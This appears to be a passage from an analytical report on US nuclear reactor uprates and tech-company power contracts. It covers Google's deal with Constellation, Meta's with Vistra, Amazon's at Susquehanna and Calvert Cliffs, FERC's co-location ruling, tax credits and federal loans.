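The small number of engineers who can review uprates may be a bigger obstacle than the hours of work required. License renewals and applications for new reactors need the same engineers. The NRC budgets 5,000 hours for an extended uprate and 1,840 for a stretch uprate, so the seven extended and two stretch applications expected in 2027 would need about 39,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 20 people, not counting the recaptures. In December 2025, the NRC and the industry held meetings on faster reviews and worked through the plans for two plants, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Process Improvements for Power Uprate Reviews*.

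Not counting Salem, Constellation has 12 applications on the March 2026 list, seven for recaptures and five for extended uprates. It has kept the plants' names confidential. The first recapture applications are due in early 2027, so a six-month review would leave time to deliver some power in 2028, as the company has promised Google.

The last extended uprate could miss Google's deadline at the end of 2032. Constellation plans to apply for it in the fourth quarter of 2030. If the NRC meets its 12-month target, Constellation will have about a year after approval to finish the work. If the review takes 31 months, as it did at Nine Mile Point 2, approval will not come until mid-2033. However, that uprate may be for a plant outside the Google deal.

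### What has gone wrong with past uprates

Uprates have a long record in the US, and most have gone well. The NRC has approved 172 since the 1970s, adding about 8,000 MW of electricity, as much as eight large reactors. Fidlow breaks the total down:

| Class | Number approved | Electricity added |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement uncertainty recapture | 73 | 1,151 MW |
| Stretch | 65 | 2,827 MW |
| Extended | 34 | 4,064 MW |

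Extended uprates account for a fifth of the approvals but half of the added power, and they have caused most of the problems. The Electric Power Research Institute (2024), an industry research body, judges the overall results positive but notes that some plants had trouble with budgets, schedules or equipment.

Monticello, a fairly small plant in Minnesota, is the best-known case of an uprate cost overrun. It had the country's first extended uprate, an increase of 6.3%, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Its owner, Xcel Energy, later combined a second uprate with work to extend the plant's life. That project cost more than twice the original estimate of about $320 million, and in 2015 state regulators refused to let Xcel earn a return on part of the money. Some of the cost was for keeping an old plant running, not for the uprate. But owners often combine the two, as Constellation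 seems to be doing at Byron and Braidwood, and opening up an old plant can reveal the need for unplanned repairs.

Quad Cities, one of the Illinois plants in the Google deal, had a different problem. Boiling water reactors have a steam dryer, a large metal structure above the core that removes droplets from the steam before it reaches the turbine. After an extended uprate at Quad Cities, steam flowed faster past openings in the pipes and created pressure waves, much as blowing across the top of a bottle makes a sound. The vibration cracked the dryers. Loose pieces could damage safety equipment, though the dryer itself isn't a safety system. Owners now analyze the vibration at each plant before an extended uprate, and Fidlow expects that owners will generally need to replace the dryer.

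Even a modest loss of reliability can cancel out a small uprate. If the example reactor has a capacity factor of 93% and gains 19 MW from a recapture, its annual output will be no higher than before if the capacity factor then falls to about 91.5%, a loss of five or six days of operation. With a 7% stretch uprate, the capacity factor would have to fall by about six points to cancel the gain.

Owners have also abandoned uprates for purely financial reasons. In 2013 Exelon, which then owned Constellation's reactors, canceled extended uprates at LaSalle and Limerick because power prices were too low. LaSalle is part of the Google agreement, and Limerick very likely is too. This strengthens the case that long contracts help uprates get built, since the market alone would not support technically feasible projects at the same plants. But power prices are much higher now, so Constellation might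 have revived the projects without a long contract.

Parts may be the tightest constraint on the current wave of uprates. Fidlow interviewed suppliers and found lead times of more than two years for steam dryers, turbines, generators, large transformers and some heat exchangers. Backlogs for some equipment reach five years or more. Few factories can make the largest castings and forgings, and steam turbine suppliers are also busy with gas turbine orders. Transformer makers are short of a special electrical steel. An owner that waits for NRC approval before ordering may therefore miss several refueling outages, but ordering earlier means risking money on equipment it can't use.

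Old plants can also have problems unrelated to the uprate. One of Salem's reactors faces an extended outage because of degraded equipment, Howland reports. An uprate adds perhaps 100 MW to a reactor of more than 1,000 MW, so an owner with limited staff will rightly fix the existing plant first.

### How much more the fleet can yield

Fidlow compares each reactor with the largest uprate that similar reactors have achieved. On this basis, US boiling water reactors could add about 6,000 MW of heat and pressurized water reactors about 7,000 MW. Together, this could produce slightly more than 4,000 MW of electricity. About half of this is already on the NRC's list of expected applications. Efficiency improvements could add another 1,000 MW.

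This total of about 5,000 MW is lower than the 6,000 to 8,000 MW that other companies and analysts expect. C2ES uses 6,500 MW, the middle of the Electric Power Research Institute's range. The estimates probably differ in how far they assume past experience limits future projects. Reactor vendors think they could go beyond that experience, to about 30% above the original heat output for boiling water reactors and 20% for pressurized water reactors. Some Swedish reactors already run at more than 25% above their original output. In the US, uprates of this size would need changes in fuel design and safety analysis, as well as new steam generators at pressurized water plants. Nobody has yet shown that such uprates would be worth the money.

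If Fidlow's estimate is right, the Google deal would use up almost 18% of the remaining potential. Owners will also tend to do the cheapest projects first. Quad Cities has already had one extended uprate, so it has less room for another than a plant that has only had a recapture.

### The federal goal of 5 GW by 2030

In a May 2025 executive order, the president told the Department of Energy to prioritize work with the industry on 5 GW of "power uprates to existing nuclear reactors" by 2030. The department has since launched the Utility Power Reactor Incremental Scaling program (UPRISE). A department official presented it at an NRC conference in 2026 (listed in the NRC's *Powering Up*).

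Uprates alone are very unlikely to reach 5 GW by then. Fidlow (2025), in *LWR Fleet Capacity Expansion Scenarios and Acceleration Pathways*, found a way to reach 5.25 GW, but only by counting other things:

| Source of extra supply by 2030 | GW |
|---|---|
| Uprates of heat output | 1.08 |
| Efficiency uprates | 0.78 |
| Restarts of closed reactors | 2.20 |
| Higher capacity factors | 1.00 |
| Refueling every 24 months instead of 18 | 0.19 |

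Uprates contribute less than 1.9 GW. The capacity factor line also looks optimistic, because it depends on the whole fleet improving by one percentage point from 92.3% in 2024, and the EIA's average for 2025 was 91%. Extra incentives would not help much with the largest uprates, most of which owners plan for 2030 to 2032. Fidlow considers their schedules largely fixed by equipment orders, NRC reviews and the need to spread the work over several outages.

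Google also uses a broader definition, since Corio counts restarts toward the goal. About half of Google's contribution by 2030 comes from the Duane Arnold restart, which would not count under the wording of the executive order.

### Tax credits and federal loans

Federal tax credits probably help these projects more than the goal does. An owner that adds clean capacity to an existing plant can choose between two credits. The production credit (45Y) pays about $30 for each MWh from the added capacity over ten years. The investment credit (48E) normally covers 30% of the capital cost. Owners get these amounts only if the project meets federal wage and apprenticeship rules.

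In June 2025, C2ES warned that Congress might remove or weaken these credits. The tax law passed the following month ended them early for most new wind and solar projects, but kept them for nuclear projects that begin construction by the end of 2033, with smaller credits for those that begin in 2034 or 2035. Constellation's uprates for Google should begin in time, although the law also added restrictions on suppliers with ties to China and some other countries.

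The better choice of credit depends on the cost of the uprate. At a 93% capacity factor and an 8% discount rate, ten years of the production credit are worth about $1,640 today for each kW added. A 30% investment credit is worth more only if the uprate costs more than about $5,500 per kW. For a recapture at $1,400 per kW, the production credit would cover the entire cost.

*Path to 5 GW* (Talbot, Bryan and Joseck, 2026), a study from Idaho National Laboratory, found that the production tax credit has the greatest effect on cheap uprates, while the investment tax credit does more for expensive ones at pressurized water reactors. In its analysis, uprates at boiling water reactors and recaptures at either kind of reactor can compete with new gas plants without any incentive, but larger uprates at pressurized water reactors need incentives to compete.

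With the production credit, many of the Google uprates would probably be worthwhile for Constellation even without Google's contract. Spread over 20 years, the length of a contract, the credit is worth about $20 per MWh, and selling the output on the open market might bring in about $59. The uprates' capital cost averages about $60 per MWh at an 8% return, which would leave about $19 per MWh for fuel, operation and profit. Without Google, though, Constellation and its lenders would bear the risk that power prices fall.

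Cheaper borrowing could reduce that risk. In October 2026, three weeks after the Google announcement, the Department of Energy offered Constellation a conditional loan of up to $5 billion for 1.1 GW of uprates at eight plants (Patel, 2026, *DOE Offers Constellation Up to $5B Loan*). The plants are in Illinois, Maryland and Pennsylvania and include Byron (Stapleton, 2026, *Byron Receiving Major Upgrades*). The loan apparently does not cover Salem, in New Jersey.

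Such loans can finance up to 80% of a project's eligible costs, according to the consultancy ScottMadden. If the loan lowered Constellation's overall cost of capital from 8% to 6%, the capital cost of the Google uprates would fall by about $9 per MWh. Constellation must still meet the government's conditions before it can borrow the money. A long contract with Google should make repayment more certain.

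## Other uprate contracts with Meta, Amazon and Google

Technology companies were already buying the output of planned uprates when Google signed with Constellation in October 2026. Meta had agreed in January to buy 433 MW of new capacity from Vistra, a Texas-based power company. Amazon's contract for the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland followed on 30 September. These are the main US contracts:

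| Buyer and plant owner | Announced | New capacity | Existing output | New capacity due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Constellation | October 2026 | 890 MW | 2,700 MW, in a separate contract | 2028–2032 |
| Meta, Vistra | January 2026 | 433 MW | 2,176 MW | 2031–2034 |
| Amazon, Constellation | September 2026 | 190 MW | About 500 MW | 2030–2032 |
| Google, Georgia Power | 2026 | About 96 MW | None announced | No date from Google |

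Google's contract with Constellation adds slightly more than twice as much capacity as the next largest uprate contract. In January, Vistra (2026) described its 433 MW as the largest US uprates supported by a corporate customer, and no larger contract seems to have appeared until October. Meta's 2025 contract at Clinton supports an uprate of only 30 MW, according to Utility Dive.

The federal government is also helping to pay for higher output from Constellation's reactors. Its $840 million contract covers more than 10 million MWh for federal buildings, according to RTO Insider's *Feds Boost Constellation Nuclear Plans with $840M PPA* (2025). Even if the buildings used 10 million MWh in five years, they would need only about 245 MW of reactor capacity, which is less than Google's agreement covers. The contract's price is public, which is rare, and works out to at most $84 per MWh, compared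 with the roughly $100 that Microsoft is paying at Three Mile Island.

Meta, however, has contracted for more power that is certain to come from reactors. Its contracts with Vistra cover 2,609 MW from named nuclear plants, while only 890 MW of the power Google is buying from Constellation is certain to be nuclear.

### Meta's contracts with Vistra

Meta is buying the entire existing output of two Ohio plants, Perry (1,268 MW) and Davis-Besse (908 MW), for 20 years. It is also buying the 433 MW that Vistra plans to add at those plants and at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania. The deal excludes Beaver Valley's existing 1,872 MW, so about 17% of the capacity Meta is buying is new. Meta announced the contracts together with agreements for new reactors from TerraPower and Oklo, according to World Nuclear News' *Meta announces 'landmark' agreements for new nuclear*.

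Meta will receive power from the plants' existing capacity years before it receives any from the uprates. Vistra expects to start deliveries from Perry in December 2026 and from Davis-Besse in December 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *Amazon and Meta agreements boost Vistra nuclear plants*. The first uprate, at Perry, is due in 2031, and Vistra plans to finish uprating one more reactor each year until 2034. If the plants run at a 93% capacity factor, Meta will have bought about 64 million MWh of existing output by the end of 2030. The full 433 MW of uprates would take 18 years to generate as much.

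Meta signed nine months before Google but will wait about three years longer for its first new megawatts. One likely reason is the size of the projects. Vistra's uprates average 108 MW per reactor, or nearly 11% of the plants' current capacity. If most of the increase comes from extra heat, they are extended uprates, which typically take five to seven years according to Fidlow. Perry's date is at the short end of that range. Constellation had also been planning uprates for years before it signed with Google, and its first project may be small.

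Vistra credits Meta with providing "the certainty needed to invest" in the uprates, and notes that all three plants were heading for retirement as recently as 2020. But Vistra agreed to buy the plants in 2023, almost three years before the Meta deal, which suggests it planned to keep them running. By 2026 they were no longer in obvious danger of closing, so Meta's contracts probably did little to keep them open in the near term.

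The contracts could matter more once the current licenses run out. Beaver Valley's first reactor is licensed until 2036, Davis-Besse until 2037, Perry until 2046 and Beaver Valley's second reactor until 2047. Meta's purchases from Davis-Besse should last until December 2047, ten years after the plant's current license expires. The case for an uprate at Beaver Valley's first reactor depends even more on renewal. Vistra expects to finish that project between 2032 and 2034, so without a new license Vistra would get only two to four years of extra output.

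Vistra says the contracts give it the certainty to seek 20-year license renewals for each reactor, though in January it promised only to begin planning. It might well have sought the renewals without Meta, since renewal is attractive to most owners while power prices are high. The NRC renewed the licenses of Constellation's Dresden plant in December 2025, according to Nuclear News, six months before Constellation announced a corporate customer there. In 2026 Constellation also applied to renew the license of its Ginna plant in New York. Meta's contracts are therefore more likely to have caused the 433 MW of uprates than any license renewals.

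### What Vistra's $4.2 billion federal loan covers

On 5 October 2026, the Department of Energy offered Vistra a conditional loan of up to $4.2 billion for the same three plants. The loan finances modernization as well as uprates, and the investments will support 20 more years of operation at plants with nearly 4 GW of existing capacity, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces $4.2 Billion Investment to Boost Nuclear Power* (2026). Because of this wider scope, the loan's $9,700 per kW ($4.2 billion divided by 433 MW) can't be fairly compared with the average for Google's uprates, which is about half as much. The offer includes an option to finance uprates at a fourth plant, Comanche Peak in Texas.

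Such loans cover at most 80% of eligible costs, so borrowing the full $4.2 billion for the three plants would imply costs of at least $5.25 billion. At the $4,200 to $7,400 per kW that C2ES found for recent uprates, adding 433 MW would cost $1.8 billion to $3.2 billion. By this rough estimate, at least $2 billion would remain for modernizing the existing plants, or more than $500 per kW of existing capacity. If that is what it takes to run them for another 20 years, it is much cheaper than building anything new.

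The loan also makes it harder to know what Meta's money achieved. Vistra attributes the 433 MW to Meta's commitment, while the Department of Energy presents the same capacity as a result of its financing. Both could be partly right, since a long contract makes borrowing easier and cheap borrowing makes a project profitable at a lower contract price. Vistra had committed to the uprates before the government offered the loan, which suggests that Meta's contract mattered more. However, Vistra may have expected federal help when it signed.

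In January, two Pennsylvania legislators praised the Meta deal for putting no burden on taxpayers. The deal still puts no burden on them if Vistra repays the loan, but the government would now share the risk if the projects go badly. Vistra must still meet technical, legal, environmental and financial conditions before it receives any money.

### Amazon and the future of Calvert Cliffs

Amazon's contract similarly combines an uprate with a license renewal. It covers 690 MW for 20 years, according to World Nuclear News' *Constellation, Amazon agree nuclear-focused power purchase deal* (2026). Constellation plans to add 190 MW to the plant's 1,790 MW between 2030 and 2032, so the other 500 MW presumably comes from existing output. New capacity would then make up 28% of the contract, a larger share than in Meta's deal with Vistra and about the same as in Google's two Constellation contracts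 combined.

Constellation says the agreement will allow $3 billion of investment. If all of it went to the 190 MW uprate, the cost would be almost $15,800 per kW, more than three times the average for Google's uprates. Even at the top of C2ES's range, the uprate would cost only about $1.4 billion, so more than half of the $3 billion is probably for something else, most likely equipment the plant needs to run for another 20 years. The two reactors first supplied the grid in 1975 and 1976, and their licenses expire in 2034 and 2036.

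Constellation says that Amazon's commitment makes the uprate possible, but only that it will "help provide" the revenue certainty to relicense the plant. The commitment should also help Constellation progress toward new reactors at the site, where it has said it will explore building 2,000 MW. Amazon hasn't ordered any of that capacity under this contract, so the 2,000 MW doesn't belong in the count of new megawatts.

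The claim about the uprate has some independent support. In November 2025, ten months before the Amazon deal, Constellation (2025) offered Maryland the same 190 MW uprate as one of several projects it could carry out "with customer support". As at Limerick, this is the seller's own statement, but Constellation made it before it had a customer to please.

The claim about renewal is weaker. Calvert Cliffs is Maryland's only nuclear plant and produces about 40% of the electricity generated in the state. If Constellation had threatened to close it, Maryland would have had strong reasons to pay to keep it open, as Illinois did for Clinton. Amazon's 500 MW is also less than a third of the existing output. Constellation must sell the other 1,290 MW elsewhere, and the revenue from those sales will also affect whether running the plant for 20 more years is worthwhile.

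Constellation may have federal help at Calvert Cliffs too, because its own conditional loan offer from the Department of Energy extends to Maryland, which has no other nuclear plant.

### Google and a regulated utility in Georgia

Google's agreement in Georgia works differently because the plant owner has no competitive market like PJM's to sell into. Georgia Power is a regulated monopoly that owns power plants and supplies the customers in its territory at rates approved by a state commission. The commission normally lets such a utility recover the cost of an uprate, plus a return, through customers' bills. Google's data centers in Georgia are among those customers, and Google has agreed to support work on its own utility's reactors rather than choose a different supplier.

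World Nuclear News reported in October that the uprates cover four reactors at the Vogtle and Hatch plants and should add about 96 MW to Georgia Power's share. Georgia Power owns roughly half of each plant, so the total gain may be closer to 200 MW. The 96 MW is all new, and Google announced no purchase of existing output alongside it.

Corio expects the agreement to bring ratepayers about $900 million in benefits from the new capacity and from energy savings across the system. A reactor is cheap to run, so each extra MWh lets Georgia Power burn less fuel at its most expensive plants, and a regulated utility generally passes fuel savings on to customers. With the extra capacity, Georgia Power can also build or buy less elsewhere.

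Corio doesn't show how Google reached $900 million. The rough check below uses the same illustrative prices as the earlier PJM examples: $50 per MWh for energy and $200 per MW per day for capacity. Georgia's actual values may differ.

| Value of 96 MW to customers | Per year |
|---|---|
| Energy: 782,000 MWh at $50 | $39 million |
| Capacity: 96 MW at $200 per day | $7 million |
| Total | $46 million |

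Over 20 years this comes to about $920 million, very close to Google's figure. But that is the gross value of the electricity and capacity, before subtracting the cost of the uprates. At $4,800 per kW, 96 MW would cost about $460 million, plus interest. Customers would gain the full $920 million only if Google paid nearly all the costs. If customers shared the costs, a $900 million benefit would require higher prices or a longer period.

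The $900 million figure also depends on how Google values money that arrives far in the future. Discounted at 8% a year, $46 million annually for 20 years is worth about $450 million today, half the headline figure. The $900 million could therefore be a realistic total over decades and still make customers' gain seem larger than it is. Without the payment terms, it's impossible to tell how much of the benefit comes from Google and how much customers would have received from an ordinary uprate they paid for themselves.

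Deals with regulated utilities can also require state approval. In Wisconsin, the cloud company Oracle plans to take part of the Point Beach plant's existing output and cover about $300 million in rising costs that other customers would otherwise pay. World Nuclear News reports that the state's Public Service Commission must approve the deal first. The deal adds no capacity, but it raises the same question of whether a data center owner is paying its full share of the costs.

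### Google and Loviisa in Finland

Google has also signed a long-term PPA with the Finnish company Fortum for up to 50% of the capacity of its Loviisa plant. The plant's two reactors have a combined capacity of about 1,000 MW, so Google could receive up to about 500 MW. Most of that is existing output, because even a 10% uprate, similar to the one at Calvert Cliffs, would add only about 100 MW.

According to World Nuclear News, the Loviisa contract provides financial certainty for uprates and for running the plant until 2050. The deal is more like Amazon's than Google's uprate contract with Constellation. Google is mainly buying electricity that the plant already produces, and the income supports both a longer life and some extra output. The published volume doesn't separate new capacity from existing capacity, so the deal can't be ranked with the American contracts. Loviisa also doesn't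 count toward the 1.5 GW of new nuclear capacity that Google says it has enabled in the US.

### Competition for the remaining uprates

The four US contracts in this section's table total about 1,610 MW of uprates, almost a third of the 5,000 MW that Fidlow estimates American reactors can still add and about a quarter of C2ES's estimate of 6,500 MW. Nearly all of this capacity has gone to three buyers within nine months. Technology companies also face competition from other industries. Walmart has contracted for 176 MW from Dresden, including a 30 MW uprate, to supply a distribution center in Illinois. The contract has two 15-year terms, starting in 2029 and 2030.

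More deals are likely. Vistra has a separate agreement with Amazon that includes options to explore uprates and small modular reactors, according to World Nuclear News. Neither company has committed to building anything under those options. The federal loan offer for Comanche Peak suggests Vistra is at least considering uprates in Texas, outside PJM.

Scarcity gives plant owners bargaining power, which they may be using to sell existing output along with the uprates. For each new megawatt, Amazon is buying about 2.6 MW of existing supply, Google 3 MW and Meta 5 MW. An owner could reasonably insist on such a package, since a long contract for a whole plant is worth much more to it than one for an uprate. The buyers also have reason to accept, because none of these uprates is due before 2028 and most will arrive after 2030. A company opening data centers in 2027 needs electricity from plants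 that are already running.

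## Contracts for plants already running: Susquehanna and Clinton

Amazon and Meta both contracted for the output of running reactors in June 2025, sixteen months before Google's agreement with Constellation. Amazon will buy up to 1,920 MW from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, and Meta will buy 1,121 MW from Clinton in Illinois. Clinton had nearly closed in 2017 and was about to lose its state subsidy. Nothing suggests that Susquehanna's owner was considering closing that plant.

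### Amazon's campus beside Susquehanna

Susquehanna has two reactors with a combined capacity of about 2,500 MW. Talen Energy, which sells most of its power in PJM's markets, owns 90% of the plant, and an electric cooperative owns the rest. In March 2024 Amazon paid $650 million for Talen's data center campus next to the plant, according to the online compilation *Wiki/Primary documents*. The campus is 960 MW, according to World Nuclear News' *New supply agreement expands Talen-Amazon partnership*, so Amazon paid about $680 per kW. That is a tiny fraction of what a cutting-edge AI data center costs, so Amazon was paying mainly for a site with a direct connection to a nuclear plant.

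The plan was to co-locate the campus, connecting it on the plant's side of the meter that records Susquehanna's deliveries to the grid. The data center would then pay nothing for the lines of the local utility, PPL Electric Utilities. In return, Talen would give up the right to sell the same capacity to PJM. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, had accepted such an arrangement for up to 300 MW in 2023.

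In June 2024 PJM asked FERC to approve an amendment to Susquehanna's interconnection agreement, the contract that governs the plant's connection to the grid. The amendment would raise the limit to 480 MW. PJM had calculated that Susquehanna could divert that much without a material effect on the grid, but that anything more, including the full 960 MW, would require upgrades first, according to FERC's *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024).

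### Why FERC refused

Exelon and American Electric Power (AEP), which own power lines in PJM, protested that the campus would use the grid without paying for it. A nuclear plant can't run in isolation, so the reactors and the data center would stay connected to the grid. Reactors also don't usually adjust their output as demand changes, so other plants would have to adjust theirs to match changes in the data center's consumption.

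The campus might also draw on the grid when a reactor stopped unexpectedly. In November 2023, the co-located facility took grid power for several hours during an outage at one reactor. Talen's subsidiary, Susquehanna Nuclear, paid for the services it had used and said it had since installed equipment to prevent a repeat.

Exelon and AEP put the cost to other customers at up to $140 million a year. Susquehanna Nuclear answered that this was simply what PPL would charge to serve a 480 MW customer, and that PPL had not built anything for the campus that it could charge other customers for. PPL also considered the estimate too high.

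Susquehanna Nuclear seems to be right about the $140 million. When a large customer joins the grid and helps pay for the lines, everybody else's share of the fixed costs falls. If the customer co-locates instead, the others miss that saving, but their bills don't rise by $140 million. The protesters' point about backup is harder to answer, because a customer who can fall back on the grid in an emergency benefits from that backup even in years when it isn't used. The $140 million indicates what Amazon stood to save by co-locating, about $34 per MWh.

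PJM's independent Market Monitor was more worried about the precedent. It warned that if every nuclear plant in PJM did the same, energy and capacity prices would rise, and plants burning fossil fuels would replace much of the lost nuclear output. Susquehanna Nuclear's economists replied that a data center uses the same amount of electricity wherever it connects, so its effect on market prices would be the same. That holds as long as Amazon would have built the data center anyway. Their argument also implies that moving Amazon's purchase onto the grid could settle who pays for the lines without changing the supply of power.

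FERC rejected the amendment on 1 November 2024 by two votes to one, with two commissioners not participating. The majority ruled on the narrow ground that PJM had not shown that Susquehanna needed special terms. PJM can depart from its standard interconnection agreement only when something specific to a connection makes the changes necessary. But PJM had taken many of the new terms from its general guidance on co-location, and other companies wanted similar arrangements.

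In its refusal, the majority acknowledged "multiple important questions unresolved" and declined to rule on them. Commissioner Mark Christie, who voted with the majority, wrote that the arrangement might prove acceptable but that the evidence did not yet show it was. Power Magazine's *Talen, Amazon Launch $18B Nuclear PPA* overstates the order by describing the refusal as agreement with the opponents, whose main concern was cost.

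The chairman, Willie Phillips, dissented. Phillips thought special terms suited a first-of-its-kind arrangement, and would have approved it while requiring PJM to report regularly on how it worked. Phillips also called the refusal a step backward for reliability and national security, because the US needs data centers to keep its lead in AI. Christie considered both claims unproven. Phillips did have some support on reliability. PPL said the amendment dealt with risks the existing agreement didn't cover, and the Market Monitor agreed, even though it opposed the amendment. The refusal left the 300 MW arrangement running without those protections.

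FERC upheld its decision in April 2025 but clarified that other companies could still propose nonstandard agreements for co-location, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Again Rejects Co-Located Load Increase Proposal at Nuclear Facility* (2025). Susquehanna Nuclear took the case to a federal appeals court, FERC records show. By then FERC had begun a wider review of co-location in PJM.

### The June 2025 contract

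Seven months after the refusal, Talen and Amazon announced a contract that didn't need FERC to approve an amendment. PPL delivers the power over the public grid, Talen acts as Amazon's retail supplier, and Amazon pays the normal transmission and distribution charges. The contract covers up to 1,920 MW, four times what FERC had refused to allow. It runs for 17 years, until 2042, and is worth about $18 billion to Talen. Cozen O'Connor, the law firm that advised Talen, gives the same figures. Amazon can use the power at any of its data centers in Pennsylvania and has options to extend the contract, according to BIC Magazine's *Talen Energy expands nuclear energy relationship with Amazon*.

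Deliveries should reach 840 to 1,200 MW by 2029 and 1,680 to 1,920 MW by 2032. The reactors could supply this much today, so the pace depends on how quickly Amazon builds data centers.

Amazon has agreed to minimum purchases that grow each year. If it takes less, it pays Talen the difference between the contract price and the market price on the shortfall, up to a cap. For example, if Amazon fell 200 MW short for a year when the contract price was $85 per MWh and the market price was $60, it would owe about $44 million. If the market price were above $85, Talen could sell the power elsewhere for more and Amazon would owe nothing. Talen is therefore fairly well protected if demand for AI is weaker than expected, at least until the payments reach the cap.

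Amazon's full volume is about 86% of Talen's share of the plant. When one reactor is down for refueling, Talen's share of the other is about 1,100 MW, roughly 800 MW short of what Amazon may need. Talen can make up the difference from its other plants, which mostly burn gas and oil. Its chief executive, Mac McFarland, says the company aims to supply as much as possible from the reactors. Even so, some of Amazon's electricity will probably come from fossil fuels for several weeks in most years.

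Talen planned to switch the campus to grid delivery in spring 2026, during a refueling outage. One of the reactors was refueling when Talen reported its first-quarter results, according to AllMind AI's *TLN Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), but it is unclear whether Talen and PPL completed the switch on schedule. In November 2026, Talen said that the Amazon contract and a new capacity sale to another customer would together account for 40% of its gross margin through 2036 (Power Online, *Talen Signs 750 MW Long-Term Capacity Agreement*, 2026). The Amazon contract is still central to Talen's plans, though its first big delivery target is more than two years away.

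The contract itself adds no capacity. Talen and Amazon agreed to explore uprates and SMRs, but neither company has committed to building any. McFarland estimated that SMRs were 11 to 15 years away.

### Meta and Clinton

Clinton's owner planned to close the plant in 2017 after years of losses, until Illinois introduced a subsidy that electricity customers pay for. The subsidy ends in May 2027, and Meta's contract starts the following month. Constellation (2025) describes the contract as essentially replacing the subsidy, with Meta paying instead of customers.

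Clinton will keep supplying the local grid, which is part of MISO, PJM's neighbor to the west. Meta gets the plant's clean energy attributes, which let it count the output toward its goal of matching all its electricity use with clean and renewable energy. Illinois customers will therefore stop paying the subsidy, but they will lose the claim to Clinton's clean power.

Clinton also needed a license renewal, because its original license would have expired in 2027, at almost the same time as its subsidy. In December 2025 the NRC extended the license by 20 years, to 2047, the year Meta's contract ends. Constellation's *NRC Renews Operating Licenses for Clinton & Dresden* (2025) puts the cost of relicensing the two plants, including equipment, at more than $370 million. It also notes that even with a renewed license, each plant's continued operation depends on whether it is financially viable.

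### When a contract keeps a plant open

An owner has reason to close a plant when it expects the plant to earn less than closing would save on costs such as fuel, staff and repairs. The original cost of construction doesn't matter, because closing won't recover it.

Suppose a plant of Clinton's size produces 9.1 million MWh a year and has a hypothetical running cost of $40 per MWh. If the market price is $30, the plant loses $91 million a year, and a contract at $45 could keep it running. If the market price is $59, as in the earlier PJM example, the plant makes about $173 million a year and would keep running without a contract, although a contract may make the owner richer or more financially secure.

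Susquehanna looks like the second case. Its two reactors share the cost of security, management and other services, and it can sell into a large power market. A federal tax credit for existing reactors, which pays more when power prices fall, also gave Talen some protection. World Nuclear News reports that the Amazon contract will minimize Talen's reliance on this credit. The contract therefore moves some of the risk of low prices from taxpayers to Amazon, but it probably did little to keep the reactors open.

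Clinton is closer to the first case. It has only one reactor, so its fixed costs are spread over fewer megawatt-hours. It also lost money for years when power prices were low, even though it was, according to Constellation, one of the best-performing nuclear plants in Illinois.

There are still reasons to doubt that Clinton would have closed in 2027 without Meta's contract. Demand for power was rising, and the federal credit for existing reactors was available to Clinton until the end of 2032. Illinois had already passed two laws to support nuclear plants and might have passed a third. The NRC renewed Clinton's license only six months after Meta signed, so Constellation had almost certainly applied before it had the contract. This suggests Constellation saw a reasonable chance of running Clinton profitably, though it doesn't prove the company would have kept the plant open, since an application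 mostly just keeps that option open.

Even a small chance of closure matters, because closure would remove the plant's entire output. If the chance was 10%, Meta's contract preserved about 112 MW on average, nearly four times the 30 MW that Constellation will add through uprates. The chance of closure was presumably higher over 20 years than in 2027 alone, since prices could fall again after the federal credit ends. Closing a reactor is also very hard to reverse. A restart is sometimes possible, as at Three Mile Island, but keeping a plant open avoids the repairs and rehiring.

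The same reasoning applies to the benefits Constellation attributes to the contract. The company cites an analysis by the consultancy Brattle Group, which found that closing Clinton would add more than 34 million metric tons of carbon emissions over 20 years and cost Illinois $765 million a year in economic output. The deal with Meta "prevents these impacts", as Constellation puts it, only if Clinton would otherwise have closed. If the chance of closure was 10%, the expected reduction in emissions would be more than 3.4 million tons.

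Brattle's emissions estimate looks fairly cautious. It comes to about 0.19 tons per MWh, around half of what an efficient gas plant emits, so Brattle presumably assumed that cleaner sources would replace part of Clinton's output.

### Oracle and Point Beach

Oracle's plan for the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin, announced in October 2026, stems more from an expensive old contract than from a need to keep the plant open. The utility We Energies sold Point Beach to NextEra Energy in 2007 and agreed to keep buying most of its output at prices that rise steeply over time. Oracle would take on 10% to 20% of the plant's generation to help supply the data center campus it is developing with OpenAI in Port Washington, according to Kiefer (2026), in *We Energies Makes Deal to Power Oracle Data Center with Nuclear Energy*. The utility estimates that this would save other customers $300 million in fuel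 costs over five years. We Energies will submit the full details to the state's Public Service Commission for approval "in the coming months", according to Conway (2026), in *We Energies agreement with Oracle expected to save customers approximately $300 million*.

The commission must also decide on a much larger contract. In August 2026 We Energies agreed to continue buying 86% of Point Beach's output until 2050 for one reactor and 2053 for the other. In May the utility's parent company was still planning to spend $2 billion to $2.5 billion to replace the plant's power, most likely with some gas and possibly renewables (Schulz, 2026, *We Energies Deal Would Buy Power From Point Beach Nuclear Plant*). The utility says the new contract will cost customers less than the current one, but it has not published the price. A consumer group, the Citizens Utility Board, wants to see the details before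 judging. This contract, which was signed before Oracle's, is the one most likely to secure Point Beach's future.

### What the buyers pay

Talen and Amazon haven't published their price, but Talen expects up to $1.4 billion a year from the contract at full volume. If Amazon takes 1,920 MW around the clock, that is $83 per MWh. If it takes only what reactors of that size would produce at a 93% capacity factor, the price is about $90. The $18 billion total implies a slightly lower average, roughly $75 to $84, depending on how fast deliveries grow. The price rises by 2% a year from 2028.

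| Buyer and plant | Price per MWh | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Susquehanna | About $83–$90 at full volume | Talen's revenue estimate |
| US government, Constellation's reactors | At most $84 | Contract value divided by volume |
| We Energies, Point Beach | $75.51 in 2026, rising to $122.45 by 2033 | Contract terms reported by Schulz |
| Meta, Clinton | Not published | |

Amazon's total cost may be considerably higher than the table shows. The $140 million estimate in the FERC case implies delivery charges of about $34 per MWh. If Talen's revenue figure excludes these charges, Amazon will pay about $117 to $124 per MWh in total. Co-location would have avoided the delivery charges, but it would have limited Amazon to much less power.

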